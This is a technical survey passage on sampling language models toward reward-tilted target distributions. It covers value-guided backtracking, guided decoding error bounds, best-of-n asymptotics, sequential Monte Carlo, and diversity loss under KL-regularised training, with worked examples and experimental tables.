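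Wrong estimates can still make the walk slow. The main guarantee, Theorem 4.1, assumes that the true potential is available for finished texts and that the estimated value of every unfinished text is within a factor of 1 + ε of its exact value. After a number of steps proportional to H² · (1 + ε)⁴ · log(1/δ), up to further logarithmic factors, the walk is at a finished text with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H). Conditional on the text being finished, its distribution is within total variation distance δ of the target. If the text is unfinished, one runs the walk again, so getting a finished text takes on the order of H³ steps across all runs.

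With exact values, the weights of all one-token extensions add up to the weight of erasing a token, so the text is equally likely to grow or shrink. Such a walk needs on the order of H² steps to cover a distance of H, which explains the H². In the long run, it spends 1/(2H) of its time at finished texts. Making it stay longer there reduces the total from about H³ to about H², which Rohatgi and colleagues suspect may be a limit for algorithms of this type. For 100 tokens, H² is 10,000 and H³ is a million, ignoring constants, while guided decoding takes 100 steps. Rejection sampling would need about (3/2)¹⁰⁰, or 4 × 10¹⁷, draws in the a/b/c example.

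The walk generalises one that Sinclair and Jerrum introduced in 1989 for problems such as finding assignments that satisfy a logical formula. They showed that rough estimates of the number of solutions are enough to sample solutions almost uniformly. Their setting corresponds to a uniform base model and a 0/1 potential, so the value of a prefix is the share of its completions that are acceptable.

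A uniform bound on the error is a strong assumption for a trained network, since a single badly misjudged prefix violates it. A second theorem needs only average accuracy and no longer requires the true potential. At each length, the ratio of estimated to exact value and its inverse must each average at most 1 + ε over prefixes drawn from the target. The number of steps rises to the order of H⁵, and the guarantee is weaker. Except for texts with a total target probability of δ, the walk gives every text at least δ/(48H(1 + ε)²) of its target probability. With H = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, this still allows a text to be about 58,000 times rarer than it should be. The guarantee rules out omissions that grow exponentially with length, which guided decoding produces in both examples when the error is a fixed size. It does not show that the output is close to the target.

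A low training loss does not guarantee even this assumption. Networks usually learn values by minimising squared error on the base model's completions. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can succeed if the only guarantee is a small absolute error in the values, or a small ratio error averaged over the base model's texts instead of the target's. In the a/b/c example at H = 100, the value of the empty prefix is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸, so an estimate of zero would be useless despite its negligible absolute error.

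### Why consistent values do not amplify errors

Guided decoding does not need this kind of repair when its value estimate is consistent, meaning that the value of every unfinished prefix is the average of the values one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. The exact value function has this property. Any consistent estimate is the exact value function for the potential given by the values it assigns to finished texts. Guided decoding with that estimate therefore samples exactly from that potential's target, which can differ from the original target.

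The only remaining error is the difference between the two targets. If the other potential is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true one for every finished text, the two partition functions are within the same factor of each other. The probability of each text is therefore off by a factor of at most (1 + ε)², which does not depend on H. For ε = 0.1 the factor is 1.21, which keeps the total variation below 0.18 at any length.

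The estimate in the a/b/c example is inconsistent. It is exact after a prefix ending in b, but the average of the estimates one symbol later is too high by a factor of 1 + ε/2. Guided decoding with this estimate samples the target of a different potential, which for strings without c is (1 + ε) raised to the number of a's. A consistent value function for that potential would give 100 a's about 13,800 times the value of 100 b's, far outside a 10% error bound. The inconsistent estimate stays within the bound at every prefix because each new estimate excludes the errors made after earlier symbols. Those errors still affect the sampled string because they influenced the choice of its earlier symbols.

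One way to get a consistent estimate is to train a second language model and define the values by the ratio of its probabilities to the base model's. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this explains why earlier work found that such implicit values guide individual tokens better than values from a separate network. This does not make the learning problem easier, because if the second model's next-token probabilities are off by a few percent at every step, the error in its whole-text probabilities can still grow with length, and the bound on finished texts fails.

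### When best-of-n comes close to the target

Best-of-n avoids these errors because it doesn't use values for unfinished texts, but at a fixed length it overshoots the target as n grows. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian et al., 2024) instead lets n grow with the length of the text. The paper assumes a memoryless model, which draws every token independently from the same distribution, and a reward that is a sum over tokens. If the target's KL from the base model is k nats per token, the paper sets n = exp(kH) for a text of H tokens.

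They first prove that best-of-n and the target have asymptotically equal average rewards. They then show that a sampler with nearly the target's reward must be close to the target if it is no further from the base model than the target is. This follows from the formula for KL-regularised regret. If the sampler's average reward falls short by s and its KL penalty is no larger than the target's, its objective falls short by at most s, so its reverse KL from the target is at most s/β. The condition on the penalty is essential. In the example with eight binary strings, the sampler that always outputs 110 has the target's average reward, but its KL from the base model is 2.08 nats, compared with 0.17 for the target.

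Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, extend this analysis to Markov models, in which the next token depends on a fixed number of preceding ones, with a reward summed over adjacent states. The target is also a Markov process. Its transition probabilities come from a backward recursion like the one for automata and are nearly constant far from the end of the text. With n = exp(kH), the KL from best-of-n to the target, divided by H, goes to zero as H grows.

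A small KL per token is a weak form of closeness. With 100 fair binary digits and a potential of 2 raised to the number of ones, each digit is 1 with probability 2/3 under the target. Here k is 0.0566 nats, which gives n = 288. The exact reverse KL is 0.67 nats, or 0.0067 per digit, but the total variation is 0.49. The number of ones has a standard deviation of 4.7 under the target and 1.9 under best-of-288. As H increases, the target's standard deviation grows like √H while that of best-of-n stays bounded. The total variation therefore tends to 1 even though the KL per token tends to 0.

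The number of draws also grows exponentially. For 100 digits it is far below the three trillion that rejection sampling needs, but for 1,000 digits it is about 4 × 10²⁴. A language model with a limited context window formally fits the Markov assumption, but it has one state for every possible window. We can't infer anything about texts of ordinary length from such a model using a limit without a rate of convergence.

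Balasundaram and Rameshwar also determine when the two distributions are exactly equal for a single draw from a continuous distribution, where ties in reward have probability zero. Let F(r) be the probability that the base model's reward is at most r. Best-of-n multiplies the base density by n · F(r)ⁿ⁻¹, and the target multiplies it by exp(r/β)/Z. These factors agree everywhere only if log F(r) is a straight line in r, which means

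F(r) = exp((r − b) / (β(n − 1))) for rewards r up to a maximum b.

The reward must therefore be b minus an exponentially distributed amount with mean β(n − 1). For example, if y is uniform between 0 and 1 and the reward is b + β(n − 1) · log y, both distributions have density n · yⁿ⁻¹.

Language models choose from a finite vocabulary, so two draws can be the same token and this condition no longer applies. The reward formula from the example then makes the two distributions close but not equal. With v equally likely tokens at 1/v, 2/v, ..., 1, the KL is about n/(8(n − 2)v²) for n of at least 4. For n = 10 and v = 100, that is 0.000016 nats. For other rewards, a larger vocabulary would not by itself bring the two distributions together.

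Randomising n helps with a different distribution of rewards. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) assume that the base model's rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. Their sampler draws n from a Poisson distribution, adds one, and returns the best of that many texts. When they choose β so that the target has the same average reward as the sampler, the KLs of the sampler and the target from the base model differ by at most 0.007 nats. By the regret formula, this difference is also the sampler's reverse KL from the target. Replacing any continuous reward with its rank among the base model's outputs makes it uniform, but also changes the target, whose potential then depends on ranks instead of the original rewards.

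Rohatgi and colleagues show that choosing the highest-valued token at each step can fail to produce a high-reward text, even when the values are exact and high reward is the only goal. In their example, the base model is uniform over binary strings of even length H. Strings that start with 0 have reward 1 if their second half is all zeros and reward 0 otherwise. Strings that start with 1 all have reward 2^(1−H/2), which is about 0.002 at H = 20. The prefix 1 has twice the value of the prefix 0, so a greedy decoder starts with 1 and gets this small reward. Sampling from the target, with the reward as the potential, gives reward 1 in a third of cases. Beam search, which keeps several of the highest-valued prefixes at each step, discards all prefixes that start with 0 unless it keeps more than 2^(H/2−1) prefixes.

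### Bounds for sequential Monte Carlo

The convergence of sequential Monte Carlo does not by itself determine how many parallel texts are enough. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, give an explicit number under two assumptions. One is that adding a token changes the estimated value by at most a factor of L. The other limits inconsistency: each estimate must be within a factor of 1 + η of the base-weighted average one step further on. They call η the Bellman error. If the sampler extends texts with the base model and uses the true potential at the end, a total variation of at most δ is certain with

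N = L⁶ · H · (1 + η)^(6(H − 1)) / (2δ)

parallel texts. If η is at most a constant divided by H, the exponential factor stays bounded and the total work is on the order of L⁶H²/δ.

For H = 100, L = 2 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives 32,000 texts when η is 0, about 12 million when η is 0.01, and about 10²⁹ when η is 0.1. These numbers are enough, but far fewer texts may suffice. In the lag example, η is 0.86, so the bound is larger still, even though the lag only applies each weight one step late and the final weights correct for the last digits. The assumption about L also excludes hard constraints such as the ban on c, because a forbidden token reduces the value to zero.

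Zhu and Lu show that the exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case for any sampler that can only draw next steps from the base model and look up estimated values. Such a sampler needs time of at least the order of (1 + η)^(2H/3) to bring the total variation down to 1/3. This is compatible with the guarantee for VGB, whose number of steps grows only polynomially with H for a fixed error, because VGB's theorem measures error differently. It requires every estimate to be within a constant factor of the exact value. A fixed Bellman error allows the estimates to differ from the exact values by a factor that can grow to (1 + η)ᴴ from the end of the text back to the beginning. When η is 1/H, this factor is at most e, so VGB's assumption holds as well.

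For plain guided decoding, Zhu and Lu bound the total variation by 2Hη. In the a/b/c example with ε = 0.1, the Bellman error η is at least 0.05, so the bound at H = 100 is at least 10. A bound that large guarantees nothing, although the actual distance is 0.19.

They also analyse a way to correct guided decoding without erasing single tokens. The sampler generates a complete text, then another, and decides whether to switch to the second by comparing how much guided decoding over- or under-produces each. This is a Metropolis–Hastings step, a standard way to correct a biased proposal. In the a/b/c example, a switch from a string with 50 a's to one with 60 would be accepted with probability 1.1⁻¹⁰, or about 0.39. When η is of order 1/H, the total work is on the order of L · H³, as in their bound for VGB, and it grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. Reducing the total variation from 0.1 to 0.001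 takes about three times the work, whereas the bound for sequential Monte Carlo grows a hundredfold.

### Which errors do the damage

The effect of an error in the values depends on more than its size. If the estimate in the a/b/c example were 10% too high after every symbol, instead of only after a, the factor would cancel and guided decoding would sample the target exactly. If the estimate randomly favoured a after some prefixes and b after others, the share of a's would stay close to one half, but the total variation would be the same as in the table because the probabilities at each step would be off by the same amount. This kind of damage comes from errors that differ between competing next tokens and recur over many steps, and it may not show up in any simple statistic.

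These proofs show that such failures can occur and how they arise. But Rohatgi and colleagues constructed both faulty estimates by hand, and the examples do not show how often a trained network makes errors of this form. The researchers also do not establish when standard training meets the assumptions of their theorems, so evidence on this has to come from experiments with trained value functions.

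## Experiments that train a generator toward a known target

A trained generator may produce only a few texts because it has missed others to which the target gives substantial probability, or because the target itself gives nearly all its probability to those few. The outputs look the same in both cases, but anyone who knows the target can tell which case applies. A better training method can help in the first case, but in the second it would only reproduce the narrow target more exactly.

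### When the target itself is narrow

The eight binary strings of length 3 illustrate both cases with one generator, which always outputs 111. At the earlier β of about 1.44, its total variation from the target is 0.70. Lowering β to 0.1, with everything else unchanged, makes each additional 1 multiply the potential by e¹⁰, about 22,000, instead of 2. The target then gives 111 a probability of 0.9999, so the generator's total variation falls to about 0.0001, and always outputting 111 is almost optimal for the objective.

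GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that common training settings produce targets of this kind. Their main tool is the ratio between the target probabilities of two texts x and y, in which Z cancels:

target(x) / target(y) = p0(x) / p0(y) · exp((r(x) − r(y)) / β).

They describe β = 0.001 as a common choice. If two texts are equally likely under the base model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the target favours the one with the higher reward by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³. If a reward model scored two good answers slightly differently, the target would in effect exclude the lower-scoring one.

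When two texts also differ in base probability, β determines which is more likely under the target. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a distribution over 100 tokens for 3,000 gradient steps. The reward had peaks of 0.75 and 1.0, and the base model made the lower peak about 6.7 times as likely as the higher one. The formula predicts equal target probabilities at β ≈ 0.132, and the trained distribution did favour the lower peak at β = 0.15 and the higher peak at β = 0.10. The target favours the higher peak by only 1.8 to 1 at β = 0.10, but by about ten billion to one at β = 0.01.

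When two texts have equal rewards, the exponential factor is 1, so they keep their base-model ratio at every β. If one correct answer is 15 times rarer than another under the base model, it is also 15 times rarer under the target. Equal rewards are common in training on mathematics problems, where every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong answer 0. GX-Chen and colleagues count such a target as collapsed, because they call a distribution multimodal only if all high-reward texts have high probability. But this target is also the filtered distribution, or close to it, and by design it preserves the base model's relative probabilities among correct answers. That is a defect only if those relative probabilities aren't worth keeping.

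Reversing the direction of the penalty does not remove the problem. If the objective penalises KL(p0‖q) instead of KL(q‖p0), the optimum is

q(x) = β · p0(x) / (Λ − r(x)),

where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Take two equally likely texts with rewards of 1 and 0.9, and again let β be 0.001. The optimum gives them probabilities of 99.5% and 0.5%. This is far less extreme than a factor of 10⁴³, but it is still narrow, and texts with equal rewards again keep their base-model ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that training on this objective is generally not the same as minimising forward KL from any fixed target. A forward-KL penalty toward the base model and a forward-KL loss toward the target are therefore different methods, despite their similar names.

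### Distillation and DPG on the motif task

The motif task has a broad target, with more than a million equally likely strings for a 14-symbol motif, so a generator that produced only a few of them would clearly have failed. Parshakova and colleagues trained their generator to imitate the tilted network described earlier, a recurrent network reweighted by features such as the presence of the motif.

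Their first method was distillation. They drew strings from the tilted network by rejection sampling and trained a new network on the accepted strings in the ordinary way. This is slow when the original sample is small, because the initial network rarely produces the motif, so most proposals are rejected. They also tried a cyclical version, which improves the proposal network after each batch of accepted strings.

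Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*, introduced a method that needs no exact samples, the distributional policy gradient (DPG). To reduce forward KL, one has to raise the generator's log-probability on texts drawn from the target. DPG draws texts from a proposal distribution q instead and corrects for the difference with a weight. For a generator π with parameters θ and a learning rate α, the update is

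θ ← θ + α · [p0(x) · φ(x) / q(x)] · ∇ log π(x), with x drawn from q.

The exact weight would also include a division by Z, but that only rescales the learning rate.

The example with eight strings shows how DPG differs from ordinary policy-gradient training, which uses the reward as the weight. In this comparison, both methods start from the uniform base model, DPG uses the generator as its proposal, and the ordinary method uses the potential as its reward. At first, both methods weight 111 eight times as heavily as 000. Once the generator matches the target, it produces 111 eight times as often as 000, and DPG's weight is 27/8 for every string, so its updates cancel on average and training stops. The ordinary method still weights 111 eight times as heavily as 000, so it continues until the generator outputs almost only 111.

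DPG had difficulty converging when the generator supplied its own proposals. Parshakova and colleagues therefore kept the proposal fixed until the generator predicted a validation set better than the proposal did, then made the current generator the new proposal. They varied the training set from 500 to 20,000 strings and measured cross-entropy on 5,000 test strings. The table gives averages over three motifs, two sets of features and two random seeds.

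| Training strings | DPG cross-entropy ÷ true entropy | DPG cross-entropy ÷ initial network's | DPG motif frequency ÷ initial network's | Distillation motif frequency ÷ initial network's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.18 | 0.76 | 282 | 225 |
| 1,000 | 1.18 | 0.76 | 240 | 218 |
| 5,000 | 1.06 | 0.87 | 35 | 29 |
| 10,000 | 1.02 | 0.97 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 20,000 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.01 |

The ratios in the first rows are large mainly because the initial network was poor. A motif's frequency cannot exceed 1, so a ratio of 282 means the initial network typically produced the motif in less than 0.4% of its strings. The motif appears in 0.1–0.2% of random strings.

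The first column gives the distance from the true distribution. The true entropy is about 14 nats, so an excess of 18% is a forward KL of roughly 2.5 nats. At 20,000 strings, the excess is 0.6%, or less than 0.1 nats.

Most of the 2.5 nats came from the tilted network rather than from DPG. Parshakova and colleagues estimated the tilted network's Z by importance sampling and found that its cross-entropy was extremely close to that of the generator trained to imitate it. The generator imitated the tilted network accurately, but that network was wrong because it had been trained on too few strings. They found the same closeness with a second target, which they specified in advance so that they could compute its probabilities exactly.

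DPG did better than distillation on motif frequency, which was 2–25% higher depending on the size of the training set. It did slightly worse on forward KL, because its cross-entropy was 0.4–1.9% higher.

The conditions favoured both methods. With 20,000 strings, ordinary training already gave a network close to the true distribution, so the generator had enough capacity to represent it. The results provide little evidence about generators that lack this capacity.

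### A generator that cannot represent the target

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, studies that case for a reward of 1 for valid texts and 0 for the rest. Here a small β does not narrow the target to a few valid texts. If the base model produces a valid text with probability A, the share of valid texts under the target is

μ = A · e^(1/β) / (1 − A + A · e^(1/β)).

The valid texts keep their relative probabilities, so the target approaches the filtered distribution as β shrinks. The total variation distance between the two is exactly 1 − μ. The effect of a given β depends on the base model. A target with 90% valid texts requires β = 0.23 if A is 10%, but β = 0.45 if A is 50%. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing μ and deriving β from it.

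If the generator can't match the target, the objective at small β ranks the imperfect candidates almost entirely by validity. In one of Dymetman's examples, the base model gives three valid texts probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two invalid texts 0.25 each. The filtered distribution over the valid texts is 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. One candidate produces valid texts 93% of the time, in exactly these proportions, and its total variation distance from the filtered distribution is 0.07. Another is valid 98% of the time but produces the same text 88% of the time, and its distance is 0.54. The second candidate's average reward is higher by 0.05 and its KL from the base model is higher by 0.78 nats, so it scores better whenever β is below 0.05/0.78, or about 0.064.

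Dymetman then trained a small autoregressive generator on strings of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A string is valid if its first and last tokens are equal, which holds for 9 of the 27 strings. The base model's third token depends on both earlier ones, and the model produces a valid string 35% of the time. The generator is a bigram model, so its third token can depend only on the second, not on the first, which it has to match. Because there are only 27 strings, Dymetman could compute the objective and its gradient exactly, and he ran 8,000 steps of gradient ascent for each β.

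| β | Entropy (nats) | Most frequent strings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread over about 19 strings |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%), 020 (1.7%), 010 (0.5%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

This result comes from a failure of the sampler, not from a narrow target. At β = 0.1, the target is within about 0.0001 total variation of the filtered distribution, which has an entropy of about 2.0 nats and gives 000 only about a third of its probability. At small β, the trained generator's total variation from the filtered distribution was about 0.67, while the best bigram model that Dymetman found reached 0.37. When he repeated the experiment with eight random base models, the average total variation at β = 0.02 was 0.70 for the trained generators and 0.36 for the best bigram models found.

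The generator's structure explains part of the collapse. A valid string's third token must equal its first, but in a bigram model the third token depends only on the second. To produce only valid strings, the model must therefore always use the same first token before a given second token. There are three possible second tokens, so such a model can produce at most three of the nine valid strings. The strings 000, 111 and 222 form one such set, and at β = 0.2 the generator had nearly collapsed to it.

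This limit does not explain the further collapse from three strings to one. In Dymetman's example, the filtered distribution gives the three repeated-digit strings a total probability of about 0.51 and 000 alone about 0.33. The reverse KL from the filtered distribution is −log 0.51, or 0.67 nats, for a generator that outputs all three strings in the right proportions, and 1.11 nats for one that outputs only 000. The objective is therefore higher for the three-string generator at every small β, but only by about 0.44β, which is 0.0044 at β = 0.01. Gradient ascent did not find this improvement.

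As a control, Dymetman also trained a generator whose third token could depend on both earlier ones, so it could represent the filtered distribution. It still collapsed at small β when training began from the base model. He attributes this to the strong early push toward validity, which drives the generator toward a single string before it can approach the target. Starting from the solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. The single-string result is thus due at least as much to the optimiser as to the restricted generator.

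Dymetman favours losses such as forward KL from the filtered distribution, which reward coverage of all valid texts. But in his example, the bigram model with the lowest forward KL produces valid text only 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the base model. Its forward KL is 1.02 nats, compared with −log 0.35, or about 1.05, for the base model, so minimizing this loss avoids collapse but leaves the generator about as far from the filtered distribution as no training at all. Drawing from the base model and discarding invalid strings would instead give exact samples, and takes about three draws per sample.

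### How the two explanations fit together

Dymetman starts from the same formula for the target as GX-Chen and colleagues, and both treat KL-regularised training as an attempt to match it. Both also agree that texts with equal rewards keep the probability ratios they had under the base model. They disagree about where diversity is lost. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that even a perfect optimiser with an unrestricted generator would often produce few different texts, because the target itself contains few. Dymetman describes a broad target that a restricted generator fails to cover.

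Much of the disagreement concerns reverse KL, which researchers often call mode-seeking. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, blame it for the loss of diversity in training on reasoning problems. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this effect depends on the generator. They fitted a two-peaked target with a single bell curve and with a distribution that could give any probability to each outcome. Reverse KL fitted the bell curve to one peak and forward KL spread it over both, but both directions recovered the whole target when the distribution was flexible. Dymetman's bigram model is limited in the same way as the bell curve. The two accounts are compatible, and which one applies to a large language model depends on how closely the model can represent its target.

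They lead to different remedies. GX-Chen and colleagues change the target with a method called mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). It chooses a threshold for good texts and picks as an anchor z the good text that the base model finds most likely. Every good text x then receives the reward

r(z) + β · (log p0(z) − log p0(x)).

The extra reward exactly cancels differences in base probability, so all good texts become equally likely under the target. It can be small. With β = 0.01, an answer that has the same original reward as the anchor but is 15 times less likely under the base model gets an extra reward of 0.027.

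MARA would not fix the bigram generator, which can produce at most three valid strings without also producing invalid ones, whatever the reward. Switching to a forward-KL loss would not help with a target that favours one text by a factor of 10⁴³. Making all good texts equally likely is also risky for ordinary language, because one fluent solution and a million garbled ones may all pass a test that checks only the final answer. The new target would then consist almost entirely of garbled text.

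GX-Chen and colleagues tried both objectives on Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model. They asked it for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave either answer a reward of 1. With the usual objective, all but one run ended up producing a single answer, usually 1, which the base model favours. With MARA, many runs produced both answers in nearly equal numbers.

A narrow target explains only part of this result. With equal rewards, the target keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so it is no narrower than the base model's distribution over the two. It also never makes 2 more likely than 1, so any run that settled on 2 was moving away from its target. MARA's success does not show how much of the result the narrow target explains, because its bonus for the rarer answer also counteracts any tendency of the optimiser to favour the more common one.

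The small experiments cannot show how much each cause contributes in a large model. The 100-token distribution has no capacity limit, the bigram model has an extreme one, and a transformer lies in between. Dymetman's exact gradients also account for every valid string at every step. In ordinary training, a generator learns only from the texts it samples, and it may never sample most of the valid ones.

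### How training favours common answers

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe such a tendency. They consider a generator that chooses among a few outcomes through a softmax, which turns one adjustable score per outcome into probabilities. Gradient ascent on average reward changes the score of outcome i at the rate

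pᵢ · (rᵢ − average reward).

The factor pᵢ gives common outcomes larger updates, even if rarer ones are just as good.

For example, suppose the correct answers A and B start with probabilities of 30% and 20%, and a wrong answer starts with 50%. The filtered distribution keeps A and B in the ratio 3 to 2. Solving the equations gives a ratio of 4.8 to 1 when the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, and 12.8 to 1 when it has fallen to 0.1%. This calculation has no sampling noise, and both correct answers remain available throughout. More exploration would not prevent this kind of diversity loss, even though it would look like a failure to explore.

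Collapse is not inevitable under expected reward for every optimiser and form of regularisation, although Sinha and colleagues conclude that it is. Average reward alone does not distinguish between A and B, so the drift comes from how the softmax scores respond to the gradient. An update that changed each log-probability by its advantage, the reward minus the average, would keep the ratio at 3 to 2. Adding a KL penalty changes the objective, and the unique optimum of the new objective also keeps that ratio. Training may still fail to reach this optimum, as Dymetman's control run did.

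Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the current probability of the outcome. The score of outcome i then changes at the rate rᵢ − pᵢ · (sum of all rewards). This rate is zero when the probabilities are proportional to the rewards. The update is the same as DPG's with the generator as its own proposal and the reward in place of p0 · φ. The target therefore doesn't depend on the base model, and A and B would end at 50% each instead of 60% and 40%.

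Sinha and colleagues tested their scaling method on a grid, which is not a text task but has a known target. An agent starts in one corner and at each step either increases one coordinate by 1 or stops. The reward is 2.6 in several small regions, 0.6 around them and 0.1 elsewhere, and the target probability of stopping in a cell is proportional to that cell's reward. They added the scaling to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm that compares rewards within a group of samples. They then compared the result with plain GRPO and with FlowRL, a method designed to match a distribution over outcomes.

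| Method | Distance from target, 2 dimensions | Distance from target, 4 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.028 | 0.00052 |
| FlowRL | 0.028 | 0.00052 |
| GRPO with inverse probability scaling | 0.003 | 0.00037 |

In two dimensions, GRPO and FlowRL put most of their probability on one of the four high-reward regions, while the scaled version covered all four. If a sampler puts more than half its probability in one of four equally probable regions, its absolute errors must add up to more than 0.5. The reported distances are much smaller than that, so they must be averages over cells. The table's two-dimensional and four-dimensional columns are therefore not comparable, because their grids have different numbers of cells. Scaling reduced the distance by 89% in two dimensions but by only 29% in four.

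The comparison also scores GRPO against a target it was not trained to match. All three methods received an entropy bonus, and the distribution that maximises average reward plus such a bonus is exponential in reward rather than proportional to it. If the bonus applies to each move, as it usually does in reinforcement learning, this optimum also favours cells that can be reached by many routes. From the corner (0, 0), there are 924 routes to the cell (6, 6) but only 2 to (1, 1). If GRPO concentrates on one region, its own optimum could therefore be part of the reason. To find out how much it contributes, one would have to compute that optimum and measure GRPO's distance from it.

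*MaD-RL* (2026) avoids this mismatch by specifying the desired distribution over outcomes directly and deriving the reward from it. The method measures how often the language model produces each outcome and compares that frequency p with the desired probability p*. The reward is p*/p for forward KL and log(p*/p) for reverse KL, apart from a constant. Suppose the target is 50/50 and the model gives 90% and 10%. The forward-KL rewards are 0.56 for the common outcome and 5 for the rare one, and the reverse-KL rewards are −0.59 and 1.61. Under either divergence, the rarer outcome gets the higher reward, and the two outcomes get equal rewards once their frequencies match the target. Reverse KL is infinite if the model produces an outcome with zero target probability, so *MaD-RL* smooths peaked targets before using reverse KL.

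Inverse probability scaling and *MaD-RL* both rely on counting outcomes, so they need outcomes that recur. In a group of 16 long texts, all 16 will usually be different. If each whole text counts as its own outcome, each then has an estimated probability of 1/16, so inverse probability scaling multiplies every reward by 16 and leaves their relative sizes unchanged. To affect such texts, the method needs a rule that sorts them into categories, such as by final answer, and it then balances only the categories.

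## Experiments on guided decoding with known targets

The proofs about guided decoding used faulty value estimates constructed by hand. Rohatgi and colleagues also ran experiments with estimates from small neural networks, which they trained in the usual way on the base model's completions. They used these estimates to compare plain guided decoding with VGB, their backtracking walk. Except where noted, both samplers used the true potential for complete strings, so only the values of unfinished strings could be wrong.

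### Learned values in the a/b/c task

In the a/b/c task, a string is valid if it contains no c. Rohatgi and colleagues tested this task at every length H from 5 to 10 with 500, 1,000 or 10,000 training strings, and repeated each combination ten times. They used a separate network for each prefix length, with one hidden layer of 128 units. They drew 10 · 2ᴴ strings from each sampler, an average of ten per valid string, and computed the reverse KL from the observed frequencies.

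VGB consistently had a lower KL than guided decoding, and its advantage was largest for the longer strings. As in the DNA task, however, counting adds noise, so with samples of this size even an exact sampler would have a measured KL of about 0.05 nats. The 10% error from the earlier hand-made example causes a KL of only 0.011 nats at H = 10. The noise adds nearly the same amount to both samplers' measured KLs, so the difference between them is still a fair estimate of the true difference.

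The growing advantage has two possible causes. Longer strings give errors more steps to accumulate, and they also make the values harder to learn. At H = 5, about 13% of the base model's strings are valid. At H = 10 only 1.7% are, so 500 training strings include about nine valid ones. Separating the two causes would require keeping the accuracy of the values fixed while changing H. The number of training strings also affected VGB's running time. With many, the number of moves grew roughly with H², as the theory predicts, but with few it may have grown considerably faster.

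### Values that depend on a parity

Rohatgi and colleagues designed a second task in which the networks learn some values much later than others. A string consists of M blocks of K bits. The base model samples the first K − 1 bits of each block uniformly at random, then sets the last bit to their parity, which is 0 if the number of ones is even and 1 if it is odd. A string is valid if every block ends in 0. Each block does so with probability one-half, so with ten blocks one string in 1,024 is valid.

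A block's parity is fixed at its second-to-last bit, so to value a prefix that ends there, a network has to compute the parity of K − 1 bits. Changing any one of them reverses the answer, so no smaller subset of the bits is correlated with it. Gradient descent usually starts from partial correlations, so it learns slowly here. The next bit is the parity itself, and the network then only has to check that each block so far ends in 0. The trained estimate therefore becomes reliable one bit too late, as in the lag example.

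The test used strings of 8 to 10 blocks, each 4 or 5 bits long, for a total of 32 to 50 bits. At successive stages of training, Rohatgi and colleagues drew 100 strings from each sampler, with a limit of one minute per string. After the earliest stages, VGB found valid strings in less time and fewer steps than guided decoding, and ran out of time less often. The advantage grew with the size and number of blocks. It appeared once the networks had learned the values at the ends of blocks but not yet the values one bit before the ends.

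An idealised calculation indicates how large VGB's advantage can be. Suppose the networks' values are exact at the ends of blocks but give no information about the parity one bit earlier. Guided decoding then gets each block right half the time, no more often than the base model. With ten blocks of four bits, it needs an average of 1,024 attempts, or about 41,000 steps. VGB needs about 2,000 moves because it can erase a bad block ending and try again. With eight blocks, guided decoding needs about 8,200 steps and VGB about 1,300 moves.

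These figures measure the time to reach a valid string, not the distance from the target distribution, even though that distribution is known exactly. Under it, each block of four bits is equally likely to be 0000, 0110, 1010 or 1100.

### Completing brackets with a trained base model

The bracket task from the first section uses a small transformer as its base model instead of a hand-written one. Rohatgi and colleagues trained the transformer from scratch on balanced strings of 32 brackets, in which square brackets had probability 0.8 and round ones 0.2. The model completes typical prefixes almost perfectly but does much worse on prefixes with many round brackets, which were rare in its training data. The main test used one random prefix of 16 round brackets, which the model completed correctly only 2.8% of the time. The researchers trained the value networks on 10,000 of the model's completions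 of this prefix.

Besides guided decoding, the baselines included two block methods. These draw several candidate continuations of a fixed length, then either keep the one with the highest estimated value (block best-of-n) or sample one in proportion to its estimated value (block rejection sampling). Rohatgi and colleagues tried block lengths from 1 to 16 tokens and from 2 to 32 candidates. No method had access to the true potential, so all could produce wrong completions. The table shows selected results, with 3,000 completions per method. Each completion has 17 tokens, including an end marker, so a block method takes 17 steps per candidate.

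| Method | Average steps | Correct | Different correct strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Guided decoding | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Block rejection sampling, 32 candidates of 8 tokens | 544 | 69.3% | 132 |
| Block best-of-n, 4 candidates of 1 token | 68 | 86.8% | 79 |
| Block best-of-n, 8 candidates of 1 token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

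Every block method that was more accurate than VGB produced at most 18 different correct strings. Momentum, which makes the walk less likely to change direction, cut the number of steps by a factor of five with little loss in accuracy or in the number of different correct strings.

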